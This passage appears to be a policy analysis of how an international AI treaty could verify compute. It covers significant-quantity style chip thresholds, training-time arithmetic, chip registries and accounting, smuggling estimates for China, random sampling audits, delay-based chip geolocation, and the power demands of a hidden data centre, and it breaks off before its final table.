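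AI inspectors would have an advantage over nuclear inspectors in tracking supply. Uranium ore is widespread, many countries mine it, and Iran learned to make its own centrifuges, whereas very few companies can manufacture the most advanced AI chips. Most of the world's supply of these chips has come from one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, which depends on lithography machines from one Dutch firm, ASML. The Protocol's cross-check of exports against imports could therefore start with a count of every chip made. DFAT criticised the nuclear cross-check for leaving out dual-use goods and refused export licences, but a chip register could include both from the start. The register would work less well for chips sold before it existed and for chips that a state makes at home and does not report.

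## How much hidden computing power would be enough to matter?

No register of AI chips will be perfect, so inspectors would need to know how many missing chips would matter. The IAEA answered the same question for uranium and plutonium by choosing an amount and a length of time.

### The nuclear yardstick

For nuclear material, the IAEA uses the "significant quantity", which its glossary of safeguards terms defines as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (enriched to 20 per cent or more), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched below 20 per cent. These planning figures allow for material lost in processing and machining, so they are a poor guide to the smallest amount that could explode.

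The "conversion time" is how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a weapon.

| Starting material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days |
| The same materials in unused chemical compounds | 1 to 3 weeks |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 3 to 12 months |

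The estimates assume that the state has already built its plants, tested the process and made the bomb's other parts. Few states would be so well prepared, but inspectors should err toward assuming that they are. Timely detection means noticing that a significant quantity is missing before the state could finish converting it, so inspectors have to check more often when conversion is faster.

These numbers are rougher than they look. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group proposed the original values in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the IAEA accepted them as such. An AI treaty body could start with a similarly rough number, but it would have to revise it far more often because the computing power needed to train an AI model changes over time, unlike the physics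 of a bomb.

### From chips to training runs

The threshold for hidden computing power has to be the number of chips that could finish a dangerous job before other states could react. It has to include time because, although a stock of highly enriched uranium does not grow while its owner waits, even a small number of chips can finish any training run if given long enough.

The size of a training run is a count of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The time it takes is:

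training time = FLOP needed ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation, the share of a chip's top speed that a real run achieves, is well below 100 per cent, partly because chips spend time waiting for data from each other. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so 10,000 of them at 40 per cent utilisation do about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take them about 290 days.

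According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2026, and the compute used to train the most compute-intensive models had been growing about fivefold a year. At that pace, the largest runs would grow from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP in about a year and a half.

| Hidden chips | Run of 10²⁶ FLOP | Run of 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
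| 10,000 H100e | 290 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 H100e | 29 days | 290 days |
| 500,000 H100e | 6 days | 58 days |

Some of these runs are too slow to be worth doing. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, put a typical frontier run at about 100 days and assume that no developer would accept more than about 18 months. They call a delay of three years or more "effectively safe" because the state of the art will have advanced by then. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, calculates that runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense, although a government working in secret might care less about economics.

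Rearranging the formula gives the number of chips needed to meet each deadline. A hidden site needs about 29,000 H100e to finish 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, about 5,300 to finish in 18 months, and about 2,600 to finish in three years. The IAEA's definition is based on when the possibility of a weapon "cannot be excluded". By a similarly cautious standard, about 5,000 H100e would be a defensible threshold if the goal is to prevent a 10²⁶ FLOP run using 2026 methods. For a 10²⁷ run, it would be about 50,000.

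The time left for detection varies even more. A site with 10,000 chips would give other states most of a year, comparable to the slowest row of the nuclear table. A site with 500,000 would finish training in six days, less time than a state would need to make weapon parts from plutonium metal. But the formula covers only the main training run. Seferis and Fist point out that developers also need time to fine-tune, test and deploy a model, and a state has to gather the chips beforehand. Inspectors would do better to count the time available from when chips go missing than from when training begins.

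### Running a finished model

A treaty that requires safety proofs for deployment also has to cover inference, which needs far fewer chips. Language models process text in tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. Seferis and Fist use the standard estimate that training takes 6 FLOP per weight for each token. Inference needs only about a third of that, for the forward pass in which the model makes its prediction. Training uses the rest to work out how to correct the weights.

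Running a model takes far less computation than training it, mainly because it processes far fewer tokens. A hypothetical model that uses 100 billion weights for each token and is trained on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Writing a 1,000-token answer would take 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which an H100 at full speed could do in a fifth of a second.

In practice, memory sets the minimum number of chips needed to run a model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the weights and leave some working space. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but will run on a cluster of only a few.

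In the table below, a "copy" is one set of weights loaded on 16 H100s. Each copy can work on about 160 tasks at once if the chips run at 10 per cent of their top speed, the model is the invented one above, and each task produces 50 tokens a second, which is faster than anyone reads.

| Hidden chips | Copies of the weights | Tasks at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100e | 1 | 160 |
| 10,000 H100e | 625 | 100,000 |
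| 100,000 H100e | 6,250 | 1 million |
| 500,000 H100e | 31,250 | 5 million |

These figures are rough, and a larger or slower model could make them several times lower, but the contrast with training would still hold. A site that needs 290 days to train a 10²⁶ model could run 100,000 instances of a finished one as soon as it had loaded the weights, with no delay equivalent to conversion time.

This is awkward for a treaty built on safety proofs, because a certificate covers particular weights, so a finished but unproven model would usually exist before every permit and after every failed proof. Barnett notes that ordinary training already leaves copies on many chips and in saved checkpoints, and that nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted them all. Barnett therefore wants states to prevent dangerous models from being trained, since controlling inference would require monitoring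 even small clusters.

How many copies would matter depends on what the model can do. If it could guide someone through making a pathogen, one copy might be enough to matter. Gaining a military or economic advantage would probably take thousands of copies. The same chips will also do more each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of reaching a given score on standard tests has fallen five- to tenfold a year for frontier models, with better algorithms accounting for a factor of about three.

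### The lines in actual proposals

The most detailed draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². For further training of existing models, the ban would start at 10²³ FLOP. Any cluster of more than 16 H100e would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. The draft bans large runs outright instead of requiring proofs, but both approaches require deciding how small a violation inspectors should care about.

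Existing laws set much higher thresholds. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that pose a systemic risk, and California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ to define a frontier model, according to a commenter on MIRI's explanation of its own thresholds. The last column shows how quickly a hidden site with 10,000 H100e would reach each threshold.

| Line | What happens there | Time on 10,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
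| 10²² FLOP | MIRI draft: monitoring starts | 42 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP | MIRI draft: ban on further training of existing models | 7 hours |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI draft: ban on new training runs | 3 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU: systemic risk | 29 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California: frontier model | 290 days |

Scher and colleagues give several reasons for setting the limit so low. Nobody knows how much training a dangerous model needs, and they think a limit that is too high would do much more harm than one that is too low. They also expect a treaty to take a year or two to come into force, and a 10²⁴ FLOP run to produce better models by then. They propose a limit on further training because, by their count, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these are public, so states cannot stop people from running them but can try to stop large modifications.

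The 16-chip line is a compromise between safety and what inspectors could enforce. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any hobbyist would cross the line by accident. MIRI estimates that, assuming 50 per cent utilisation and a faster, less precise number format, 16 chips would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. Scher and colleagues think that sites of 100,000 chips are easy to find and that sites of 10,000 are probably also fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters of 16.

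That concession is serious, and another commenter on the same post took it further. If 10²⁰ FLOP, about 27 hours on one H100, were enough to build a superintelligence, no inspectorate could enforce a limit that low, so the commenter concluded that a sensible plan should not depend on enforcing one. MIRI starts from what might be dangerous and accepts a limit that may be unenforceable. Baker and colleagues' cut-off for large-scale use, which works out at very roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, is closer to what inspectors could check, but they concede that it leaves a gap below it. Neither approach produces a number known to be both safe and enforceable, and at present there may not be one.

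### Better methods lower the number

Developers need less computing power each year to reach the same level of capability, because training methods and data improve. If the requirement falls threefold in a year, a hidden site then needs a third as many chips to do the same harm in the same time.

Estimates vary widely for how fast algorithmic progress reduces the computing power needed to train a model to a given capability. Scher and colleagues use a threefold reduction a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* has a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds that the requirement halves every two months, based on the models that reached each level of capability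 with the least training computation so far.

| Yearly fall in the requirement | Chips needed now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 10,000 | 3,300 | 1,100 |
| 10× | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 60× | 10,000 | 170 | 3 |

The bottom right-hand cell is not meant literally. But even at the slowest rate, the site needed would shrink within two years from one that inspectors could probably find to one they might well miss. Barnett thinks governance based on computing power would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

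The estimates are based on little data. Epoch AI found published rates ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, often fitted to a handful of models whose training compute was a guess. Most estimates also leave out improvements in post-training, the further training that follows a model's main run.

A small hidden site may gain less than these rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes that help more as training runs grow. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which underlies today's language models. In the paper's experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If progress depends on scale in this way, a state with a fixed stock of hidden chips would miss much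 of it. However, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the paper extrapolates from there to 10²³, so the effect may be weaker or stronger in real frontier runs.

Better data reduces the computing power a hidden project needs. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities for about 3 per cent of its training compute. A hidden project usually builds on others' work, so the high estimates for catching up may describe it better than the low estimates for the field as a whole.

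To keep its limits on computing power from becoming too high, the MIRI draft restricts research that would make training more efficient. It also lets the head of the treaty's technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency, for 30 days, after which the governing states must approve the change. A treaty that only required safety proofs would need at least the power to change its limits quickly, because a fixed limit would soon be too high.

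### Training spread over distant sites

Chips in a training run have to keep exchanging updates to the weights, so developers usually put the chips in one place with very fast connections. Newer methods let each group of chips run independently for longer between exchanges and compress the updates it sends. These methods don't reduce the total computation, but they let developers divide it among sites so that no single site has to be large.

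*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between companies that link their own data centres and communities that train a model together over the internet. Companies have already trained several frontier models across more than one data centre. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, a large training run does not need one contiguous site, contrary to conventional belief.

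Training over the internet is much further behind. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimated that the largest models trained this way used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. In March 2026, *Covenant-72B* reported the largest collaborative run of this kind so far, which trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per weight per token, that comes to about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is some 200 times less than a 10²⁶ FLOP run but already about half of MIRI's 10²⁴ limit.

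Training a model across distant sites can still make it worse. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a small model trained across three supercomputers in different places. Communication took only 6 per cent of the time, and no data was lost when sites dropped out. But after 20,000 training steps, the model had a perplexity of 34.7, against 28.2 for one trained in a single place. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. This is a single result, and the gap could shrink or grow at larger scales. For now, a state that scattered its chips would probably have to accept a worse model or train for longer.

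Distributed training can spread one run across several sites, so inspectors should apply the threshold to a state's total stock of undeclared chips, not its largest undeclared site. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several sites of about 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run, so they recommend tracking chips more than buildings. The MIRI draft treats chips as one cluster if they share a building, have a fast enough connection or work on the same job. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* proposes adding a limit on total memory, which it estimates would nearly double the cost of a secret distributed run and require five times as many separate groups of chips.

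### If everyone else moves ahead too

One objection to all these thresholds is that legal AI development continues while a hidden programme runs. A state with 10,000 hidden chips needs 290 days for a 10²⁶ run. If the largest legal runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will be about 3.6 times larger by then. Legal developers also benefit from better algorithms, perhaps more than the hidden site does. On this view, a hidden programme matters only if it is large relative to the legal frontier, which is why Seferis and Fist consider it enough to delay a violator by three years.

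The argument is good if the fear is that a cheater will overtake its rivals, but it is much weaker for harms that do not depend on who is ahead. A model that can help make a pathogen is no safer because a better model exists elsewhere, and Scher and colleagues expect some AI-enabled weapons to be much easier to use than to defend against. They also point out that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if those chips are a small share of the world's total.

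The objection also assumes that the treaty lets legal developers keep training larger models. The MIRI draft would cap new legal runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, so a hidden run of 10²⁶ would be a hundred times larger than the legal limit. A treaty based on safety proofs would let rivals go on training larger models but deploy only those they could prove safe, so the value of cheating would depend on how long the proofs took. If a proof took weeks, a hidden site of 10,000 chips would give its owner very little advantage. If it took years, the owner could be using systems comparable to ones its rivals had built but were not yet allowed to deploy.

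## Can the world's AI chips be counted well enough to show that some are missing?

Inspectors could find a state's total stock of AI chips by looking for hidden data centres or by tracking chips from the factory. Scher and Thiergart would do both but rely mainly on tracking chips, partly because small sites are easy to hide. They calculate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and they think a determined government could conceal a site of that size if it had the chips. Inspecting every large data centre would also waste effort, because more than 80 per cent of the industry's electricity in 2024 went to work other than AI. Some sites also run classified government networks. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips.

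AI chips come from few sources, so chip accounting can compare the number made with the number declared, destroyed or lost. Inspectors have to track each chip from the time it is made, because a missing one is hard to find. Scher and Thiergart note that AI chips have no distinctive physical traits and look like other computers from a distance.

### From factory to data centre

Most AI chips start as a design from a company such as Nvidia, which owns no chip factories. A manufacturer, usually TSMC, prints many copies of the design on a silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into individual pieces called dies. Other firms, mainly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the fast memory that sits beside each die. A packaging plant joins the die and memory into a finished chip, and companies such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo build the chips into servers.

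After that, the chips reach customers by different routes. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that some customers buy directly from Nvidia or a server maker, while others buy through a handful of large distributors and then through small resellers scattered around the world.

| Step | What a treaty body could record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
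| Design | Which products count as AI chips, and their speed in H100e | Definitions go out of date |
| Fabrication | Wafers processed and working dies per wafer | Factories treat these figures as trade secrets |
| Memory | Memory stacks shipped to each packaging plant | Different chips use different numbers of stacks |
| Packaging | Each finished chip's serial number and cryptographic key | Inspectors need access to the plant |
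| Server maker | Which chips went into which server | Owners can move chips later |
| Distributor and reseller | Each sale, with buyer and destination | Many small firms, and papers that can be forged |
| Data centre | Chips on site, repaired and scrapped | The owner keeps the records |

The best place to start the count is the packaging plant, where each chip first becomes a separate, identifiable object. Records from earlier production steps can then be used to check that count. For example, an H100 has five working stacks of memory, so a plant that received five million stacks cannot have finished more than a million H100s.

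Records are sparse at the end of the supply chain. Avellar and Grunewald note that US rules do not require most owners of exported chips to keep inventory logs, although one class of approved foreign data centres must keep them and report twice a year. Nvidia and the server makers are generally not liable for what happens after a distributor resells their chips, unless they knew that the buyer meant to divert them. An auditor can take a random sample of chips and trace their contracts, shipping papers and warehouse logs, but Avellar and Grunewald rate this check as weak because they expect it to catch only violators of low to moderate sophistication. A state would normally be more sophisticated than that.

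### The accounting identity

The sum itself resembles the nuclear formula for material unaccounted for:

discrepancy = opening stock + production − destroyed − declared

As an invented example, suppose the world starts a future year with 140 million H100e, makes 61 million and scraps 1 million. The expected stock at the end of the year is then 200 million. If all states together declare 198 million, then 2 million are missing, or 1 per cent of the expected stock. The real stock was probably about 22 million H100e at the end of 2025, so a 1 per cent gap then would have left about 220,000 unexplained.

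A gap of 1 per cent is two million H100e. The last section put the amount worth worrying about at roughly 5,000 H100e for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and 50,000 for 10²⁷, so the gap is 400 times the lower figure and 40 times the higher one. To rule out a hidden stock of 5,000 by arithmetic alone, the count would have to be accurate to 0.0025 per cent.

Nuclear inspectors have faced a milder version of this problem for decades. A reprocessing plant the size of Rokkasho in Japan is designed to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. Inspectors expect a measurement error of around 1 per cent, or 80 kg a year, which is ten significant quantities. They therefore supplement the accounting records with cameras, seals and frequent visits.

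Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they are separate objects, whereas plutonium in a reprocessing plant is dissolved in liquid and operators have to estimate how much there is. Clerical mistakes would mostly cancel out if they were as likely to add a chip as to drop one. If each of 200 million records had a 1 per cent chance of being wrong by one chip, the net error would typically be about 1,400 chips.

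A gap of 2 million would therefore have to come from errors that mostly go in the same direction, such as unreported sales or unconfirmed scrap. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year because of faults. At that rate, a stock of 200 million would lose 900,000 a year. The rate is based on only about five replacements a year, so it could easily be off by half. Even so, if a treaty accepted owners' word that chips had failed, owners could hide a very large stock. Inspectors would have to see the failed chips or take them away.

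A gap in the worldwide count also doesn't show which state is responsible. To identify the state, the treaty body would need a separate account for each country, with every export matched to an import.

### What smuggling has shown so far

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have been moving them there. This smuggling gives some idea of how well anyone can track chips today, without a treaty.

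Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken a median of 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's computing power, 3 per cent of the world's, and more than 130 times the 5,000 H100e threshold.

Epoch AI based this figure on two estimates. The diversion estimate starts with indictments and news reports, which described about 282,000 H100e as diverted or missing. Epoch AI lowered that total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that never arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, and got 530,000 (180,000 to 1.6 million). The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers inside China by the number of chips each one handles, and comes to 700,000 (230,000 to 2.3 million).

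The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumes between 10 and 80 per cent, with a median of 25 (a note in the same report gives the range as 10 to 60). The median relies on estimates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips. If the known cases involved 150,000 H100e, the true total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and 1.5 million at 10 per cent.

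The two estimates overlap, which is mildly reassuring, but they aren't independent. They share some cases, and the resale model uses earlier work from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

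The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is a small-scale example of chip accounting. According to reporting that Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by late 2025, but Nvidia's own survey of its sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The difference is about 50,000 chips, or 37 per cent of those imported, which Epoch AI converts to about 111,000 H100 equivalents. Such a gap does not show where the chips went. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) reports that internal documents recorded $13.3 billion of Megaspeed contracts for Nvidia equipment but did not prove that any of it had reached China.

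The US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist on 23 November 2026. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that the department's notice cited a significant risk of diversion, which is a lower standard than proof, and that the company has denied wrongdoing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate on 3 December that smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips into China (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*), but he did not say how many. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, called that number the most important thing for the hearings to establish. McGuire wants investigators to work through Nvidia and all its customers to find out how many chips went to which data centres, information that a working registry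 would already hold.

The other large case involves people at the server maker Super Micro. US prosecutors allege that they sent $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that was passing them on to China, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100 equivalents. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China, in April and May 2025. The indictment became public in 2026, months after those shipments.

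Avellar and Grunewald describe the allegation that defendants in the Super Micro case staged an inspection using non-working copies of servers, with matching labels and serial numbers, while the real ones were already in China. A government could stage a more convincing inspection than a few employees could. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that machines run, examine labels for tampering, and confirm in advance who will meet them.

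C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched public records instead. It found 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes over about six months. It also found 50 diverted shipments, worth $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Together, these chips and shipments are worth well under 1 per cent of the value alleged in the Super Micro case alone. C4ADS says its count almost certainly understates the problem, and the comparison suggests that public trade records reveal scattered small shipments far better than large organised ones.

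### When the buyer is a state

Chip smugglers have to find customers, which makes them visible. Epoch AI estimates that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through dealers whom journalists can observe. CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. A government stocking its own secret data centre would not need to advertise, and it could control the customs records. Epoch AI's median detection rate of 25 per cent is therefore probably too high for chips that a government is hiding.

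If a treaty allows a state to own AI chips, the state could buy them legally and leave some out of its declaration instead of smuggling them. That would be easier in some ways, but it would create a record of the sale abroad, which inspectors could compare with the declaration. The smuggling figures do not measure this kind of cheating, so the 3 per cent is not a forecast of what states would hide.

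Audits would help too. Today the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces US chip controls around the world, often without the right to enter foreign companies or read their records. BIS's whole budget was $191 million in 2025, according to CNAS, less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro indictment. Under a treaty, governments would have agreed in advance to let inspectors in, and the seller's country would also have a duty to report.

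Avellar and Grunewald propose a central registry of chips' serial numbers and owners. BIS would pick chips from it at random and require their owners to send them to a nearby US embassy or other office within a day or two, where staff would check them and send them back. A treaty body could run the same scheme from its own offices. If a state declared a million chips and 5,000 were not where it said, a random request for 600 would include at least one of the missing chips about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰). If 5,000 were missing from ten million, inspectors would need to request about 6,000 chips for the same chance of finding one.

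Sampling tests only whether the declared chips are there. A chip that never entered the registry can't be drawn, so sampling helps far more to check that a declaration is correct than that it is complete. Inspectors would still need production records to know that the missing chip existed. Scher and Thiergart also suggest cameras and perimeter controls at declared sites, so that chips cannot leave between visits, and gathering chips into fewer data centres to make this affordable.

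### Asking a chip where it is

A cheaper check uses a secret cryptographic key that advanced chips already carry. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs it with its key and sends it back, and the landmark times the reply. The signature shows which chip answered, and the time sets a limit on how far away it can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

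Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip to a chip and back takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 km if the signal travelled by fibre, or 1,500 km if inspectors cautiously assume the full speed of light. Combining these distance limits from several landmarks gives an estimate of the chip's location, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains.

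A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, because the signal can't travel faster than light. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is far away, since the network or the chip itself may have caused the delay. The method also assumes that the key is still inside the chip, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted it could make another device answer in the chip's place. They think existing chips are probably not secure against the most capable states. Avellar and Grunewald add that an attacker who controlled a landmark could falsify the measurements, and that a chip in a crate or a warehouse cannot answer.

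They nevertheless rate the method highly, partly because it is cheap. They cite estimates of under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks.

Location checks work better for export controls than for a treaty. Export officials mainly want to know whether a chip is in China. TechInformed reports that Nvidia's tool estimates which country a chip is in, much as ordinary internet services do. Treaty inspectors would need to know whether the chip was in a declared building or a hidden one across the city, which would take a landmark inside or very near every declared site. A hidden chip would not respond, and inspectors would know it was missing only if the registry showed that it existed.

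In December 2025 Nvidia announced monitoring software that customers could choose to install themselves, and said its chips contained no tracking hardware. Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025) reported that the location feature would start with the Blackwell generation, while Nvidia studied whether older chips could use it. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the software mandatory for specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States. Radar Digital reports that the software already covered more than 100,000 chips. Even if all of those were powerful Blackwells, they would be only about 1 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

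The proposed US Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where exported chips are. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026, but it had not become law by early December. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported in November that the bill was one of three on chip security that might be added to the annual defence bill. The semiconductor industry's trade association had called its requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately agreed that they could be met.

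The committee's text lets the Commerce Department choose the method, such as timed replies or periodic audits. Rehman (2026), who is not a lawyer, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" doesn't mean unannounced, so an owner could prepare for an audit. The department would also have up to a year to impose the requirement.

According to McGuire, an administration rule of 16 November requires licences to export AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule will give officials better records of new sales to countries with a high risk of diversion, but not of chips already there.

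All of these measures are American, which is a problem for a treaty. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that China's cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors that would give the United States access to its chips. Nvidia denies that any exist. China would have little reason to accept inspection through software that an American company controls, so both sides would probably have to examine the design and help run the landmarks. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that treaty hardware should aim for the IAEA's standard, which is that inspectors can detect tampering. Making chips impossible to tamper with would be much harder, and may not be achievable against a state.

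### Chips made before the treaty

A registry of AI chips started tomorrow would begin without a count of the chips that already exist. Scher and Thiergart noted in 2024 that there were millions of AI chips and that, as far as they knew, nobody was tracking them centrally. The number has grown considerably since. Adding new security hardware to old chips wouldn't solve this, because engineers would have to find the chips first.

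Inspectors could use sales records to work out how many AI chips exist, much as the IAEA reconstructed South Africa's nuclear history from old operating records. This would work fairly well for large cloud companies, which buy in bulk and keep invoices, and worst for chips that passed through several resellers.

Owners of chips smuggled into China have good reasons not to report them, even to their own government, so China could make an honest declaration that omits the equivalent of several hundred thousand H100s. Inspectors would see the same discrepancy whether the state was hiding chips or had failed to find them. An amnesty for owners who came forward in the first year might help inspectors tell the two cases apart, although the United States would have to accept that the chips stayed in China.

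Time would only partly reduce the risk from hidden chips. If the world's stock grew to 200 million H100e, the 22 million that existed at the end of 2025 would be only 11 per cent of it, but the threshold is an absolute number of chips, so the smaller share would help little. At 0.45 per cent a year, faults would remove only about 2 per cent of a hidden stock in five years. The chips would fall behind newer ones in speed and energy use, but better algorithms would let their owner do more with them.

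### Chips made inside the state under suspicion

Accounting is weakest for chips a state makes itself, because the state then controls both the production figure and the declaration, as Iran does with its home-built centrifuges.

A factory's output is also hard to infer from outside because yield, the share of dies that work, varies for ordinary technical reasons. Suppose a plant processes 10,000 wafers a month, each with room for 60 large dies. It makes 240,000 good dies a month at a yield of 40 per cent and 270,000 at 45 per cent. If each die is roughly as fast as an H100, the difference of 30,000 a month is several times the lower threshold. Inspectors who knew only the number of wafers could not tell the two cases apart. They would have to count finished chips inside the plant and compare them with the memory it received, a comparison that is harder if the state also makes its own memory.

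Foreign production records can also mislead inspectors if they don't name the real customer. CNAS says that both China's SMIC and Taiwan's TSMC made Huawei's Ascend chips, which it counts among China's sources of computing power. TSMC came under US investigation for its role. McGuire says the November rule also restored restrictions meant to stop Chinese shell companies from having AI chips made at TSMC and Samsung.

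How much China's domestic chip production matters depends on how fast it grows. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) projects that, if the United States strictly enforces its chip controls, it would have 17 times as much computing power as Chinese firms by 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly, but only 5 times as much if it grows quickly. If the American total is similar in both cases, Chinese firms would have more than three times as much computing power with fast growth as with slow growth, and most of the extra chips would come from factories that no foreign inspector visits.

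Tracking the machines that make chips would help narrow this uncertainty. Scher and Thiergart think that monitoring critical equipment, such as ASML's most advanced lithography machines, could probably prevent secret production of advanced chips for years. That would limit new factories, but older machines already in China can still make chips. Inspectors would need regular access to the plants that use them, which China would have to allow.

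## Can a hidden data centre be seen from outside?

Unrecorded chips still need a building, electricity and cooling, so other states might find them without the owner's help. Arms-control treaties call the satellites and other remote sensors that states use for such checks "national technical means". In their 1972 agreements on missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or deliberately hide things from them. Missile silos suited this kind of checking because few other structures look like them, whereas a data centre can look much like a warehouse.

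### How much power a hidden site would need

Nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, so a site's power determines both its electricity supply and its cooling:

site power = number of H100e × kilowatts per H100e × overhead

Cooling and other support equipment add an overhead of 20 to 50 per cent to the power used by the computers (IT power), according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*.

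The power needed per H100e depends on the chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100e on 237 megawatts (MW) of IT power, or 1.2 kilowatts each. Huawei's chips are less efficient. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the company's campus in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100e on 170 MW, or 2.1 kilowatts each. Newer chips need much less power per H100e, and Epoch AI expects Omaha to reach 904,000 H100e on 395 MW in 2028, or 0.44 kilowatts each. The totals in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) imply a world average of about 0.7 kilowatts.

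The table applies these figures to three sizes of hidden site, with an overhead of 30 per cent.

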